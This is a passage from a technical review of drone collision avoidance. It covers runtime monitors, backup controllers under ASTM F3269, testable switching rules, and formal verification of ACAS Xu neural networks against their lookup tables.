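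This guarantee holds whatever the primary controller does, so a manufacturer can retrain a network that chooses manoeuvres without verifying the backup again. But the guarantee is harder to obtain for air traffic than for terrain. Auto GCAS compares its predicted recovery path with a stored map of the ground, which does not move. Hobbs and colleagues suggest coming to rest or flying in a circle as states that could belong to B. Neither is safe indefinitely among aircraft that the drone cannot detect, so a drone with a blinded camera has to end its backup manoeuvre on the ground. Any proof then has to rely on assumptions about the traffic the drone meets on the way down.

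The design also suits learned decision logic better than learned perception. A monitor that has both aircraft's correct positions can calculate that a network's chosen turn leads to a collision, but if a camera network misses the other aircraft, the monitor has no position to use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes between monitoring safety conditions and monitoring the ODD. A drone that relies on a learned detector needs to monitor its ODD, for instance by measuring glare, because it cannot measure the danger directly.

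### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) states this design as numbered requirements. It replaced a 2017 edition, and ASTM lists it as active. It applies to any unverified function on an unmanned aircraft, not just to collision avoidance.

The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor or the backup uses them. For example, it can reject a heading of 400 degrees or a position that jumps farther than the aircraft could have flown. These checks cannot reveal an aircraft that the detector never reported.

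Designers may use the system only in conditions where at least one monitor and at least one backup work. With M for the conditions each monitor covers and B for those each backup covers, the permitted conditions are

D = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

Suppose a drone's monitors can recognise glare and water on the lens but not haze, and its only backup is to land, which works over fields but not over a lake. The system then covers glare and a wet lens, but only over fields. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the designer has to add monitors and backups for the uncovered conditions or forbid flight in them. Each condition's description should list any failed equipment. Otherwise, a rule-based manoeuvre that needs the camera's tracks could count as a backup for a blinded camera.

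The standard also distinguishes two limits. The "predefined bounds" are the limits of safety, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses them. The "trigger threshold" lies inside these bounds, far enough from them for the backup to act before the aircraft crosses them.

Designers are required to quantify all delays from sensor input to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful transients during a switch, detect failures of the monitor and the other trusted components, and make sure the backup's output is available when the monitor selects it. An acceptable false-alarm rate and the prevention of rapid switching back and forth are only recommended.

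F3269 contains no thresholds for visibility or distance. Designers derive their own and put them in the aircraft's specification. A regulator therefore needs the specification as well as a declaration of compliance with F3269 to judge when a drone would switch and how often it would do so unnecessarily.

### From a vague rule to a testable one

The rule "leave autonomous mode in poor visibility" has no threshold, the same flaw as the PYCASX table's exclusion of any adverse weather. It also doesn't specify how the drone measures visibility, how long poor visibility must last, or what the drone should do next.

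NASA researchers built a tool called FRET to remove such gaps. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers using FRET must write each requirement in a fixed grammar, with fields for the flight mode, the triggering condition, the component, the timing and the required response. FRET then translates the requirement into temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time such as "always" or "at every moment in the last five seconds". The team planned to limit the available variables to quantities that the drone's software can obtain, so a requirement could not refer to "poor visibility" unless something on board measures it.

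Precise wording also makes errors easier to find. The team's example requires a drone to stay at least 250 feet from other aircraft horizontally or 50 feet vertically. The FRET version requires more than 250 or more than 50 feet, so a drone exactly 250 feet away at the same height satisfies the English rule but not the formal one. That difference hardly matters in flight. The more serious error is that 250 feet is far too close for a trigger threshold, since an aircraft closing at 80 metres per second covers that distance in less than a second.

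A testable version of the visibility rule might look like this, using invented values for a drone whose ODD requires at least 7.5 kilometres of visibility.

| Part of the rule | Value | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Visibility estimated from contrast in the forward camera's images, once a second | Compare with a ground instrument in haze |
| Threshold | Below 8 km | Feed in readings of 7.9 and 8.1 km |
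| Persistence time | Three readings in a row; a missing reading counts as low | Feed in two low readings and then a high one, which must not cause a switch |
| Maximum delay | 4 s from the fall in visibility to the first fallback command | Time it on the drone's own computer |
| Target mode | Fly to the nearest prepared site and land | Trigger the rule at several points on the route |
| Re-entry condition | At least 9.5 km for 60 s, with no avoiding manoeuvre in progress | Feed in visibility that drifts around 8 km |
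| Logged fields | Time, readings, threshold version, mode, position and tracks of other aircraft | Reconstruct the switch from the log alone |

The half-kilometre between the threshold and the ODD limit gives the drone time to react when visibility declines gradually. At the edge of a fog bank, visibility could fall by more than half a kilometre within the four-second delay, so the manufacturer also has to test sudden changes. The measured quantity could also be the score that Christensen and colleagues compute from recorded data, since their method always gives the same result for the same records.

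Engineers can turn such rules into software with RTLola, developed at the German research centre CISPA, or with NASA's Copilot. Both treat sensor readings as streams of values and compute further streams from them, such as averages, distances and alarms. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) develops an RTLola specification for a drone near other aircraft. The specification raises an alarm when another aircraft is within a set distance and has not moved away at any update for five seconds. The monitor checks this once a second, so the alarm can come six seconds after the approach begins. An aircraft closing at 80 metres per second covers 480 metres in that time.

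The tutorial's monitor calculates distance directly from latitude and longitude and checks it against a limit of 0.1. If the unit is degrees, the limit is about 11 kilometres from north to south but 7 kilometres from east to west at Frankfurt's latitude. This is harmless in a tutorial, but a specification for real flights needs actual distances with stated units.

The monitor also stops tracking an aircraft after ten seconds without a new position, on the assumption that the aircraft is out of range. That makes sense for radio broadcasts, but with a dazzled camera the same rule could drop an aircraft that is close and still approaching. A drone that finds traffic by camera should treat the loss of a nearby track as a possible reason to switch.

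Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, wrote a well-clear monitor in Copilot. It triggers when two aircraft are too close horizontally and vertically, or soon will be. The monitor uses four thresholds to define "too close" and "soon": horizontal distance, time to closest approach, difference in height, and time until the aircraft reach the same height. DAIDALUS, NASA's reference software for detect and avoid, also defines well clear by thresholds on distance and time.

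### How far away the drone must detect traffic

The range calculation for the delivery drone's ODD allowed time for tracking another aircraft and climbing out of its way. If a fault occurs just as the aircraft comes within range, the monitor also needs time to recognise the fault, and a person or program needs time to decide what to do. With R for the detection range and v for the closing speed, as before, the drone then needs

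R ≥ v · (t_monitor + t_decision + t_manoeuvre)

Under the visibility rule, up to a second can pass before the next reading, and processing and switching take up to another second. Waiting for three low readings adds two seconds. The table assumes a closing speed of 80 metres per second, a 12-second manoeuvre and no extra time for the automatic decision.

| Arrangement | Monitor | Decision | Manoeuvre | Minimum range |
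|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low reading, automatic switch | 2 s | 0 s | 12 s | 1,120 m |
| Three low readings, automatic switch | 4 s | 0 s | 12 s | 1,280 m |
| One low reading, human takeover | 2 s | 10 s | 12 s | 1,920 m |
| Three low readings, human takeover | 4 s | 10 s | 12 s | 2,080 m |

The ten-second takeover time is an assumption that needs testing in experiments with pilots. Even the shortest range in the table exceeds one kilometre, the distance within which Amazon's engineers expect to detect small aircraft reliably. A drone with a one-kilometre detection range would need a faster manoeuvre, slower traffic or another source of tracks.

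The formula also assumes that the drone has the data to choose which way to move. If the fault has blinded its only sensor, the drone cannot detect an aircraft that arrives afterwards, even if that sensor can detect aircraft at 1,120 metres in good conditions. The drone then has to use a track from before the fault or from another sensor, or land.

### False alarms and persistence

A monitor that checks once a second and has a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per check raises an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one caused a switch and the errors were independent, about 70% of 20-minute flights would include at least one unnecessary switch. An operator with 100 drones in the air would see an unnecessary switch about every ten seconds.

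Unnecessary switches can be dangerous, for example if the fallback is to land near a road. They can also lead people to disable the monitor. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers ran a study in which pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, and they set that as the limit. Delivery drones have no pilot on board, but a delivery company could be tempted to loosen a threshold if it kept making drones return with their parcels.

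Requiring several low readings in a row reduces false alarms, but how much depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which gives one false switch in about 280,000 hours. But a drop of water that spoils one image will probably spoil the next one too. If each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the same 3.6 false readings an hour come in about 0.36 runs, and 81% of those runs last at least three readings. The rule would then cause a false switch about every three and a half hours.

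Persistence can also delay detection of a real fault. The last column below assumes that the monitor flags a real fault in 80% of readings, each independently of the others.

| Rule | False switches per hour, independent errors | False switches per hour, lasting errors | Real fault detected within four readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low reading | 3.6 | 0.36 | 99.8% |
| Two of the last four | 0.011 | 0.32 | 97% |
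| Three in a row | 0.0000036 | 0.29 | 61% |

If false readings persist, requiring three in a row before switching is a poor rule for this monitor. It prevents only a fifth of the false switches and often fails to detect a real fault for several seconds. A second monitor that measures a different quantity would help more. Manufacturers should therefore use experiments with real sensors to measure how long false readings last as well as how often they occur.

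### Returning to machine-learned avoidance

Scott and colleagues illustrate Copilot with a thermostat that turns the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. Between those temperatures it leaves the heating as it is, so small changes in temperature do not repeatedly switch it on and off. The visibility rule works the same way: the drone leaves machine-learned avoidance below 8 kilometres and may return to it only at 9.5 kilometres or more. With a single threshold of 8 kilometres, visibility that drifted between 7.8 and 8.2 kilometres could make the drone alternate between delivering its parcel and diverting to land.

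F3269 requires the monitor to be able to return control to the unverified function, but it does not require separate thresholds for switching away and switching back. In one of its examples, the unverified function regains control as soon as its output is back within the threshold that triggered the switch. Hobbs and colleagues call such a system "unlatched". A "latched" system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for instance, continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground, while other systems keep the backup in control until a person resets them.

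Separate thresholds do not prevent repeated switching when the fallback changes what the monitor measures. A drone that turns away from the sun gets a clear image, which could satisfy any limit on glare. If it then returns to its route, it faces the sun again and has to turn away again. The re-entry condition should therefore apply to the path the drone is about to fly. The drone can calculate the sun's angle along that path before it returns. The rule could also limit how often the drone may return, for example by making the second switch to the fallback in a flight final.

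Switching in the middle of an avoidance manoeuvre needs its own rule. Suppose another aircraft will pass in eight seconds at the drone's present height, and the drone starts climbing at 5 metres per second. After three seconds it is 15 metres higher. If a visibility alarm then makes it descend to land at 3 metres per second, it will be back at its original height just as the other aircraft arrives. If it had climbed for three more seconds and then levelled off, it would have been 30 metres above the other aircraft.

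The drone should therefore normally finish the manoeuvre before it lands, since the track it is using predates the alarm. But if the alarm casts doubt on that track, for example because the aircraft's estimated position has jumped, the drone has to choose a new manoeuvre using whatever other information it has.

Returning control to the network in mid-manoeuvre can also cause problems, because networks that imitate ACAS X tables take the previous advisory as an input. If the fallback has started a left turn but the network's stored advisory is still "clear of conflict", the network may advise a right turn that it would not have advised with the correct input. The drone should either wait until the other aircraft has passed before switching back or update the stored advisory to match the manoeuvre it is flying.

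### What an auditor needs

An auditor has to be able to tell which switching rule was on board, whether the drone followed it and which declared limit it enforces. In the Copilot well-clear monitor, the four thresholds are inputs from outside the program. This lets engineers adapt the monitor to different aircraft, but two drones with identical software could then switch at different distances. The manufacturer therefore has to give each set of thresholds a version number and record the version loaded for each flight.

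The auditor should also be able to replay each switch. RTLola can run the same specification in flight and on recorded data, so the auditor can run it on the logged readings and check that the switch occurs at the same moment. The log has to contain the values the monitor received and their arrival times, because values recalculated or corrected after the flight could give a different result.

The log also has to cover the whole flight. Auto GCAS records data about each activation, which is enough to study false alarms but not to find times when the system should have acted and did not. At one 100-byte record a second, a complete log of the monitor's inputs on a drone would take 360 kilobytes an hour. The drone could store images only from the seconds around a switch or a lost track.

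In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe applying RTLola at Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. They tested their monitors on recorded logs, in simulation, on the aircraft's own hardware and then in flight, although not every monitor went through all four stages. Changing the specification after the first stage would have invalidated earlier results, so the engineers kept it fixed and wrote separate software to connect it to each test environment.

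One of their rules requires a remote-control computer to switch to its second controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the first, so an auditor can test the maximum delay directly. Another requires each log message to be numbered one higher than the last, which reveals missing entries. In the flight tests on a cargo drone, the monitor reported to the ground station and did not trigger any fallback. The project is good evidence that a company can use one specification first to analyze logs and then to monitor flights, but it did not test automatic switching.

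The auditor also has to trust that the rule was translated correctly into flight software. Scott and colleagues built a tool that tries to prove that a Copilot specification and the C program generated from it trigger the same alarms at the same times. It found several bugs in Copilot itself, including one that made the C program return 1 instead of 0 for the sign of zero. For the well-clear monitor, the tool completed the main proof in less than a second. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked this way on drones, to warn of dangerous mode changes such as engaging the autopilot without a GPS signal.

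These proofs show that the code implements the specification, but not that the thresholds are well chosen. To check the thresholds, the auditor needs to trace each row of the ODD table to a trigger and a test. The table below does this for three conditions in the delivery drone's ODD, again with invented values.

| ODD row | Trigger | Test that it switches | Test that it does not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
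| Visibility of 7.5 km or more | Three readings below 8 km | Flight into haze, with a ground instrument for comparison | Clear air over a plain, low-contrast field |
| Sun at least 20° from the line of sight | Planned heading within 25° of the sun | Routes towards a low sun at several times of year | Same routes under a high sun |
| No water on the lens | Blur above a set level in two of four images | Measured drops on the lens, with the sun in front and behind | Dry lens during fast turns |

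If an ODD row has no trigger, it needs another safeguard, such as a check before launch. A trigger that matches no ODD row may be left over from an earlier version or may reflect a limit the manufacturer has not declared.

### When the monitor fails with the camera

The monitor may fail together with the system it monitors. In the visibility rule, the detector and the monitor both use the forward camera, so a drop of water on the lens could hide an aircraft while adding sharp, bright edges that the monitor measures as good contrast. The two might also share a computer, a power supply or a flaw in their training data.

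A monitor can lose most of its benefit if even a small share of the faults it should detect also disable it. Suppose the camera system develops a dangerous fault once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of such faults, whatever their cause. An undetected fault then occurs once in 100,000 hours. If a tenth of the faults also disable the monitor, and it misses 1% of the rest, undetected faults occur about once in 9,200 hours.

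It is best to give the monitor information from sources other than the camera. F3269 allows, but does not require, several monitors with dissimilar methods and inputs. A drone can calculate the sun's angle without using the camera, for example. It could also check whether its camera detects a nearby aircraft that is broadcasting its position, much as Baumeister and colleagues' Volocopter monitor compares ADS-B broadcasts with a second sensor to detect false broadcasts. This check would test everything from the lens to the network, but only when such an aircraft is in view.

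Simple checks can detect a monitor that has stopped working. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that components send regular "heartbeat" signals and that software reject implausible values. RTLola can evaluate a rule at fixed times even when no data arrive, so it can detect a frozen sensor. These checks cannot detect a monitor that keeps producing plausible but wrong values, so independent inputs are more important.

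The drone also needs a rule for what to do when it detects that its monitor has failed. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because an unreliable recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground and the pilot is normally still in control. A delivery drone has no pilot on board, so it should switch to its fallback mode instead. Under this rule, each additional monitor adds another possible cause of unnecessary switches, and the manufacturer has to include monitor failures in the declared false-alarm rate.

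## Formal proofs for neural networks with an exact backup

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a drone stops using machine-learned avoidance in haze. Engineers can avoid that choice when a neural network imitates a lookup table, because the table already lists the right answers. Before the drone flies, they can find the states in which the network disagrees with the table and store the table's answers for those states in a small table, called a safety net, to use in place of the network's. The evidence for the safety net consists of proofs and exhaustive checks, which can cover every listed state but apply only to the decision logic.

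### ACAS Xu and its tables

Most of this work concerns ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family designed for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs, which make up the encounter state and include the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Once a second, the logic selects one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

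The scores in the tables come from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A computer works backwards through the model and gives every advisory in every state a score that balances the risk of collision against needless alerts. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the resulting tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the states where scores change smoothly leaves 120 million states with five scores each, which still take up more than two gigabytes.

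Modern hardware can hold that much, but *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted a version that would run on older computers, and they considered anything below 120 megabytes small enough.

The 2016 team had tried merging similar parts of the table without machine learning. At its smallest, the merged table took 173 megabytes and changed the best advisory in almost 12% of states. A neural network took 2.4 megabytes and changed it in 2%. The network was much slower than the original table, so the 2018 team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. In simulated encounters, the final networks did about as well as the original table.

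The networks reproduce scores as well as the best advisory because ACAS Xu needs them when its sensors are uncertain. It considers several possible states sᵢ, gives each a weight b(sᵢ), and selects the advisory *a* with the highest value of

Σᵢ b(sᵢ) · Q(sᵢ, a)

where Q is the score. It can also combine scores to handle several intruders at once.

### What verifiers proved about single decisions

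*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that, unlike simulation, can rule out a bad advisory in a state that nobody simulated. Each hidden unit in the ACAS Xu networks calculates max(0, x), so it either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to linear equations. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex therefore starts with no units fixed and splits a unit into its two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise.

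To prove a property, an engineer uses Reluplex to search for an input that violates it. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every input in the chosen range, including those between the table's entries. However, Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, and there is no guarantee that rounding never affects a result.

The team tested ten properties, six of them on only one network each. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Another search found an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and some searches ran out of time.

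Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues later looked for dangerous advisories in a simplified vertical system, the basis of the VCAS networks in PYCASX (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019). They counted an advisory as unsafe if, after the aircraft had followed it for a second, even the strongest climb or descent might not prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They ran 42,032 Reluplex searches for states in which a network gave an unsafe advisory although a safe one existed, and found 3,957. Most involved "clear of conflict". Some may be false alarms, because the team slightly enlarged the unsafe regions to give them the straight edges that Reluplex needs.

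### Following an encounter to its end

Closed-loop verification analyses the networks and the aircraft's motion together to check whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, which proofs about single decisions do not show. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this for the 45 networks by working backwards from collisions.

They divided all possible NMACs into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft would have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the NMAC. They repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active, they had found a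 path from a safe start to an NMAC.

Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before running the network, to keep the number of states finite. They then replayed the paths they found on the original networks without rounding. Within about a minute they confirmed near mid-air collisions (NMACs), even though they assumed perfect sensors, an instant response to each advisory and an intruder flying straight.

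In one case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving clear of its path, but the networks turned the drone back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both bearings are directly behind the drone, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

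Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 590 to 710 knots. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a near mid-air collision with the original networks. The networks accept speeds down to 100 feet per second (30 metres per second), so a delivery drone cruising at 20 metres per second would be too slow for them.

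These results do not show how much of the danger came from compression, because Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the lookup table. In one case, a slow drone started turning as soon as a fast intruder came within range and still could not get clear, so an exact copy of the table might have done no better.

### A hybrid that stores the exceptions

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treated the table as the specification and set out to guarantee that their system would follow it. Their method has five steps:

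1. Divide the encounter states into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
2. For each box, calculate every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Pass the box if all of those advisories also appear at its corners in the table.
4. Store each box that fails, along with the table's answers.
5. In flight, check whether the current state is in a stored box. If it is, use the table's answer, and otherwise run the network.

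For the third step, the team first used DeepPoly, a fast tool that overestimates the range of a network's outputs, so any box that passes is certain to be acceptable. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided.

The proof covers whole boxes, including the states between table entries, but it is weaker where the table's advice changes. In 87% of boxes the table allows only one advisory, so the network has to match it. In the rest, the network may give any advisory found at a corner. If the corners include both strong left and strong right, a network that switches between the two inside the box could still pass.

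The team also restricted the problem by fixing τ at zero, the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. This left 304,000 boxes defined by distance, bearing and relative heading, while covering all the speeds would have taken 36.8 million. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, since slower aircraft get similar advisories. Bak and Tran's results cast doubt on this, because many of their collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, whereas the two fixed speeds are nearly equal.

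### Checking every entry

If the software rounds each state to the nearest table entry before running the network, engineers can test every input the network will receive. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran the HCAS and VCAS networks on every entry in the two tables and stored each entry for which the network's answer was wrong.

They also compared network designs, training each one five times. The designs had two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer and one of three activation functions, the formulas that determine a unit's output. Networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units left the fewest exceptions for their size. The max(0, x) function did better than the two newer alternatives. Training a network only to pick the best advisory worked better than training it to reproduce all the scores.

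| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| States in the tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of states left to the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

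Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB that a full ACAS X table needs, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But the full standard covers more conditions. For example, it covers speeds up to 600 knots, while HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. The researchers warn that a production version would be considerably larger.

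A fairer comparison is with a plain table that stores only the best advisory for each of the same states. At one byte per state, this table would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both tables are smaller than the corresponding safety net with its networks, so the networks save no memory in either case. Much of the combined size of the VCAS safety net and networks is due to a wasteful storage format, and the team estimates that a better one would cut it to about 20 MiB. But the plain VCAS table could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because four bits are enough to encode nine advisories.

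The guarantee of correct answers applies only at the table's entries. HCAS has entries every nine degrees of bearing, so rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that moves its position sideways by almost 800 feet, more than the 500-foot radius of an NMAC. Christensen and colleagues say the rounding departs from the original tables, which they describe as interpolating between scores. However, both the 2016 and 2018 papers on ACAS Xu describe looking up the nearest entry, so the departure may be small for horizontal advisories.

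Rounding can also hide the fact that a state is outside the table. If a drone is flying at 66 feet per second, the table's closest speed is 200 feet per second, and the safety net would return the advisory for that speed without warning. PYCASX's system ODD allows speeds from zero to 600 knots, so a system that combined that ODD with these HCAS tables would need a separate monitor to check that each input is within the table's limits.

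### Storing the table without learning

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) question whether the networks match the table well enough to be useful. They compared five of the 45 published networks with a set of ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where its answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn.

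As with detection rates, an overall average could hide this gap, because most states are clear of conflict.

The result is much worse than the 90% to 94% agreement on turns that Julian and colleagues reported in 2016. Part of the difference may arise because Boniol and colleagues used five tables of about 90 million states each, whereas the original had 120 million in total. The 2018 team also left one penalty out of the training scores and added it to the networks' output afterwards, so a comparison without that step would count extra mismatches. The low figures therefore don't establish how well a network can imitate a table, but they are a reason to test a network against the exact table it replaces.

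Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram gives an answer after a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits that encode a state. Where different series lead to the same remaining questions, the diagram stores those questions only once. For example, if distant aircraft never require a turn, a few questions about distance can determine the answer for millions of states.

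The team encoded each state in 30 bits, numbering the values so that neighbouring ones differ in a single bit. This makes nearby states more likely to share parts of the diagram. The order of the questions also affects a diagram's size, and an automatic search for a better order cut one diagram from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000. The team then converted the diagrams into a program and checked it against every entry in the tables.

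The five diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, about 12 megabytes in all, while each table takes 944 megabytes. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the scores. A table of only the best advisories, at one byte per state, would take about 90 megabytes, 32 to 50 times the size of each diagram. The diagrams are far below the 120-megabyte target and reproduce the best advisory in every listed state.

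The team also timed ten million random states on several computers. The times below are in microseconds.

| Computer | Network, average | Diagram, average | Network, longest | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 0.45 | 3,010 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 7.4 | 16,358 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 2.9 | 5,267 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 5.4 | 4,574 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 3.1 | 1,400 | 188 |

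Every diagram lookup on a programmable chip took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds. The network timings need repeating because the shortest on the desktop was nine nanoseconds, too little time for the roughly 13,000 multiplications in one evaluation. The longest time in the table is less than 2% of the one second available, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer either method for a single lookup.

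The diagrams also make it practical to check properties of the table itself. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten Reluplex properties and found that four fail for at least one of the five tables. Two of those four originally concerned scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the tests of those two cannot be identical to Reluplex's. A third, the rule that a nearby intruder approaching from the left should produce a strong right turn, fails for some states in which the previous advisory was already a right turn. Reluplex proved this rule for only one network, so both results can be correct. Engineers still have to decide whether the table or the rule describes the behaviour they want, and a safety net would copy the table even if they chose the rule.

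### Whether a network is needed

For one intruder in a precisely known state, a decision diagram works better than a network because it is exact and small and needs no training.

The remaining argument for networks is that they can output approximate scores with little overhead. A diagram that stores only the best advisory lacks the scores needed to combine several possible states or several intruders. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding them would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. However, the hybrid's proof covers only which advisory scores highest in a single state, not the weighted sum that ACAS Xu uses under uncertainty.

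Suppose an intruder is equally likely to be in either of two states, and higher scores are better. The numbers are invented.

| | State 1: left | State 1: right | State 2: left | State 2: right | Average: left | Average: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Network | 10 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

In each state, the network and the table rank the same advisory first, so neither state would be in the safety net. Yet the network turns the drone left and the table turns it right. Such errors are plausible because Julian and colleagues found in 2018 that their training method widened the gap between the best advisory and the next best. The networks that Christensen and colleagues chose avoid the problem only by giving up the scores, so they have the same limitation as the diagrams.

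A network would therefore be worth its complications if the drone needs the scores and its computer cannot hold the full table. The table was originally compressed because older certified computers had limited memory, but the designer of a new delivery drone may be able to choose a computer with enough memory for it. Without such a computer, the designer would need a proof that covers combined scores as well as single states.

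### Auditing the switch

A safety net is much easier to audit than a rule for leaving autonomous mode in haze. It switches to the backup when the current state is on a stored list, so there is no threshold to tune and no persistence time. An unnecessary switch does no harm, because the backup gives the advisory that the specification requires. If DeepPoly and the slower tools cannot verify a box, the engineers can still add it to the list, which takes only a few bytes. In the rounded version, switching back and forth every second is also harmless, because the network and the backup both return the table's answer.

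An auditor can repeat the whole check. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured, checking every state would take less than a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS. The auditor should use the drone's own type of processor, because small rounding differences can change the result when two outputs are nearly equal. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the check and rebuild the exception list every time it retrained a network. Christensen and colleagues have published their networks, exception lists and code, so others can check their figures.

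In the design comparison, the median share of exceptions was at least ten times lower for VCAS than for HCAS, but in the final systems the average share was about six times higher for VCAS. This reversal is worth checking. A few poor VCAS networks could explain it, since they would raise the average more than the median.

The method also suits EASA's evidence requirements. Applicants normally have to estimate how well a network will perform on data it has not seen, and statistical estimates for large networks tend to be too loose to be useful. A complete table has no unseen entries, so Christensen and colleagues can replace the estimate with an error of zero over the listed states. Pagetti (2023) defines the model ODD for ACAS Xu simply as the ranges of the table's inputs. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) sets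 out reusable patterns for arguing that such a hybrid meets the industry standard under development, which would help an auditor trace each claim to its evidence.

The flight log would have to record the measured state, the rounded state, the advisory, and whether the advisory came from the network or the stored list. It would also have to record the version numbers, as required for any switching rule.

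### Errors that reach the table

The guarantee does not cover the software that estimates the encounter state. If a camera system puts an intruder at 5,000 feet when it is at 3,000, the safety net returns the correct advisory for 5,000 feet. Weighting several possible states helps with ordinary measurement errors, but only if the weights reflect how large the sensor's errors can be in the current conditions.

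Engineers cannot build the same kind of backup for the camera's network because it has no reference table. Even if each of the 1.25 million pixels in a ViSafe frame could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power of 1.25 million possible frames, too many to list in a table.

Verification tools can still prove some things about image networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. But an engineer first has to define mathematically which images a proof should cover. This is fairly easy if each pixel in a photograph may become slightly lighter or darker, but much harder if there is water on the lens with the sun behind it, because the droplets can brighten, blur and distort large parts of the picture in ways that depend on the lens and the angle of the light. Engineers have to test a detector with real cameras to find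 out how far away it can still pick up an aircraft in those conditions.

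## Experiments on sensors and monitors in poor conditions

A test team can measure a detector's range by flying a real aircraft towards it and recording where the first track appears. Repeating the flight in glare, haze or rain shows how much each condition reduces that range, and running a monitor at the same time shows whether the monitor detects the reduction. Researchers have measured range this way in clear air, but they have flown few encounters in bad conditions and have mostly tested monitors on tasks other than finding aircraft.

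### A camera and a radar on one helicopter

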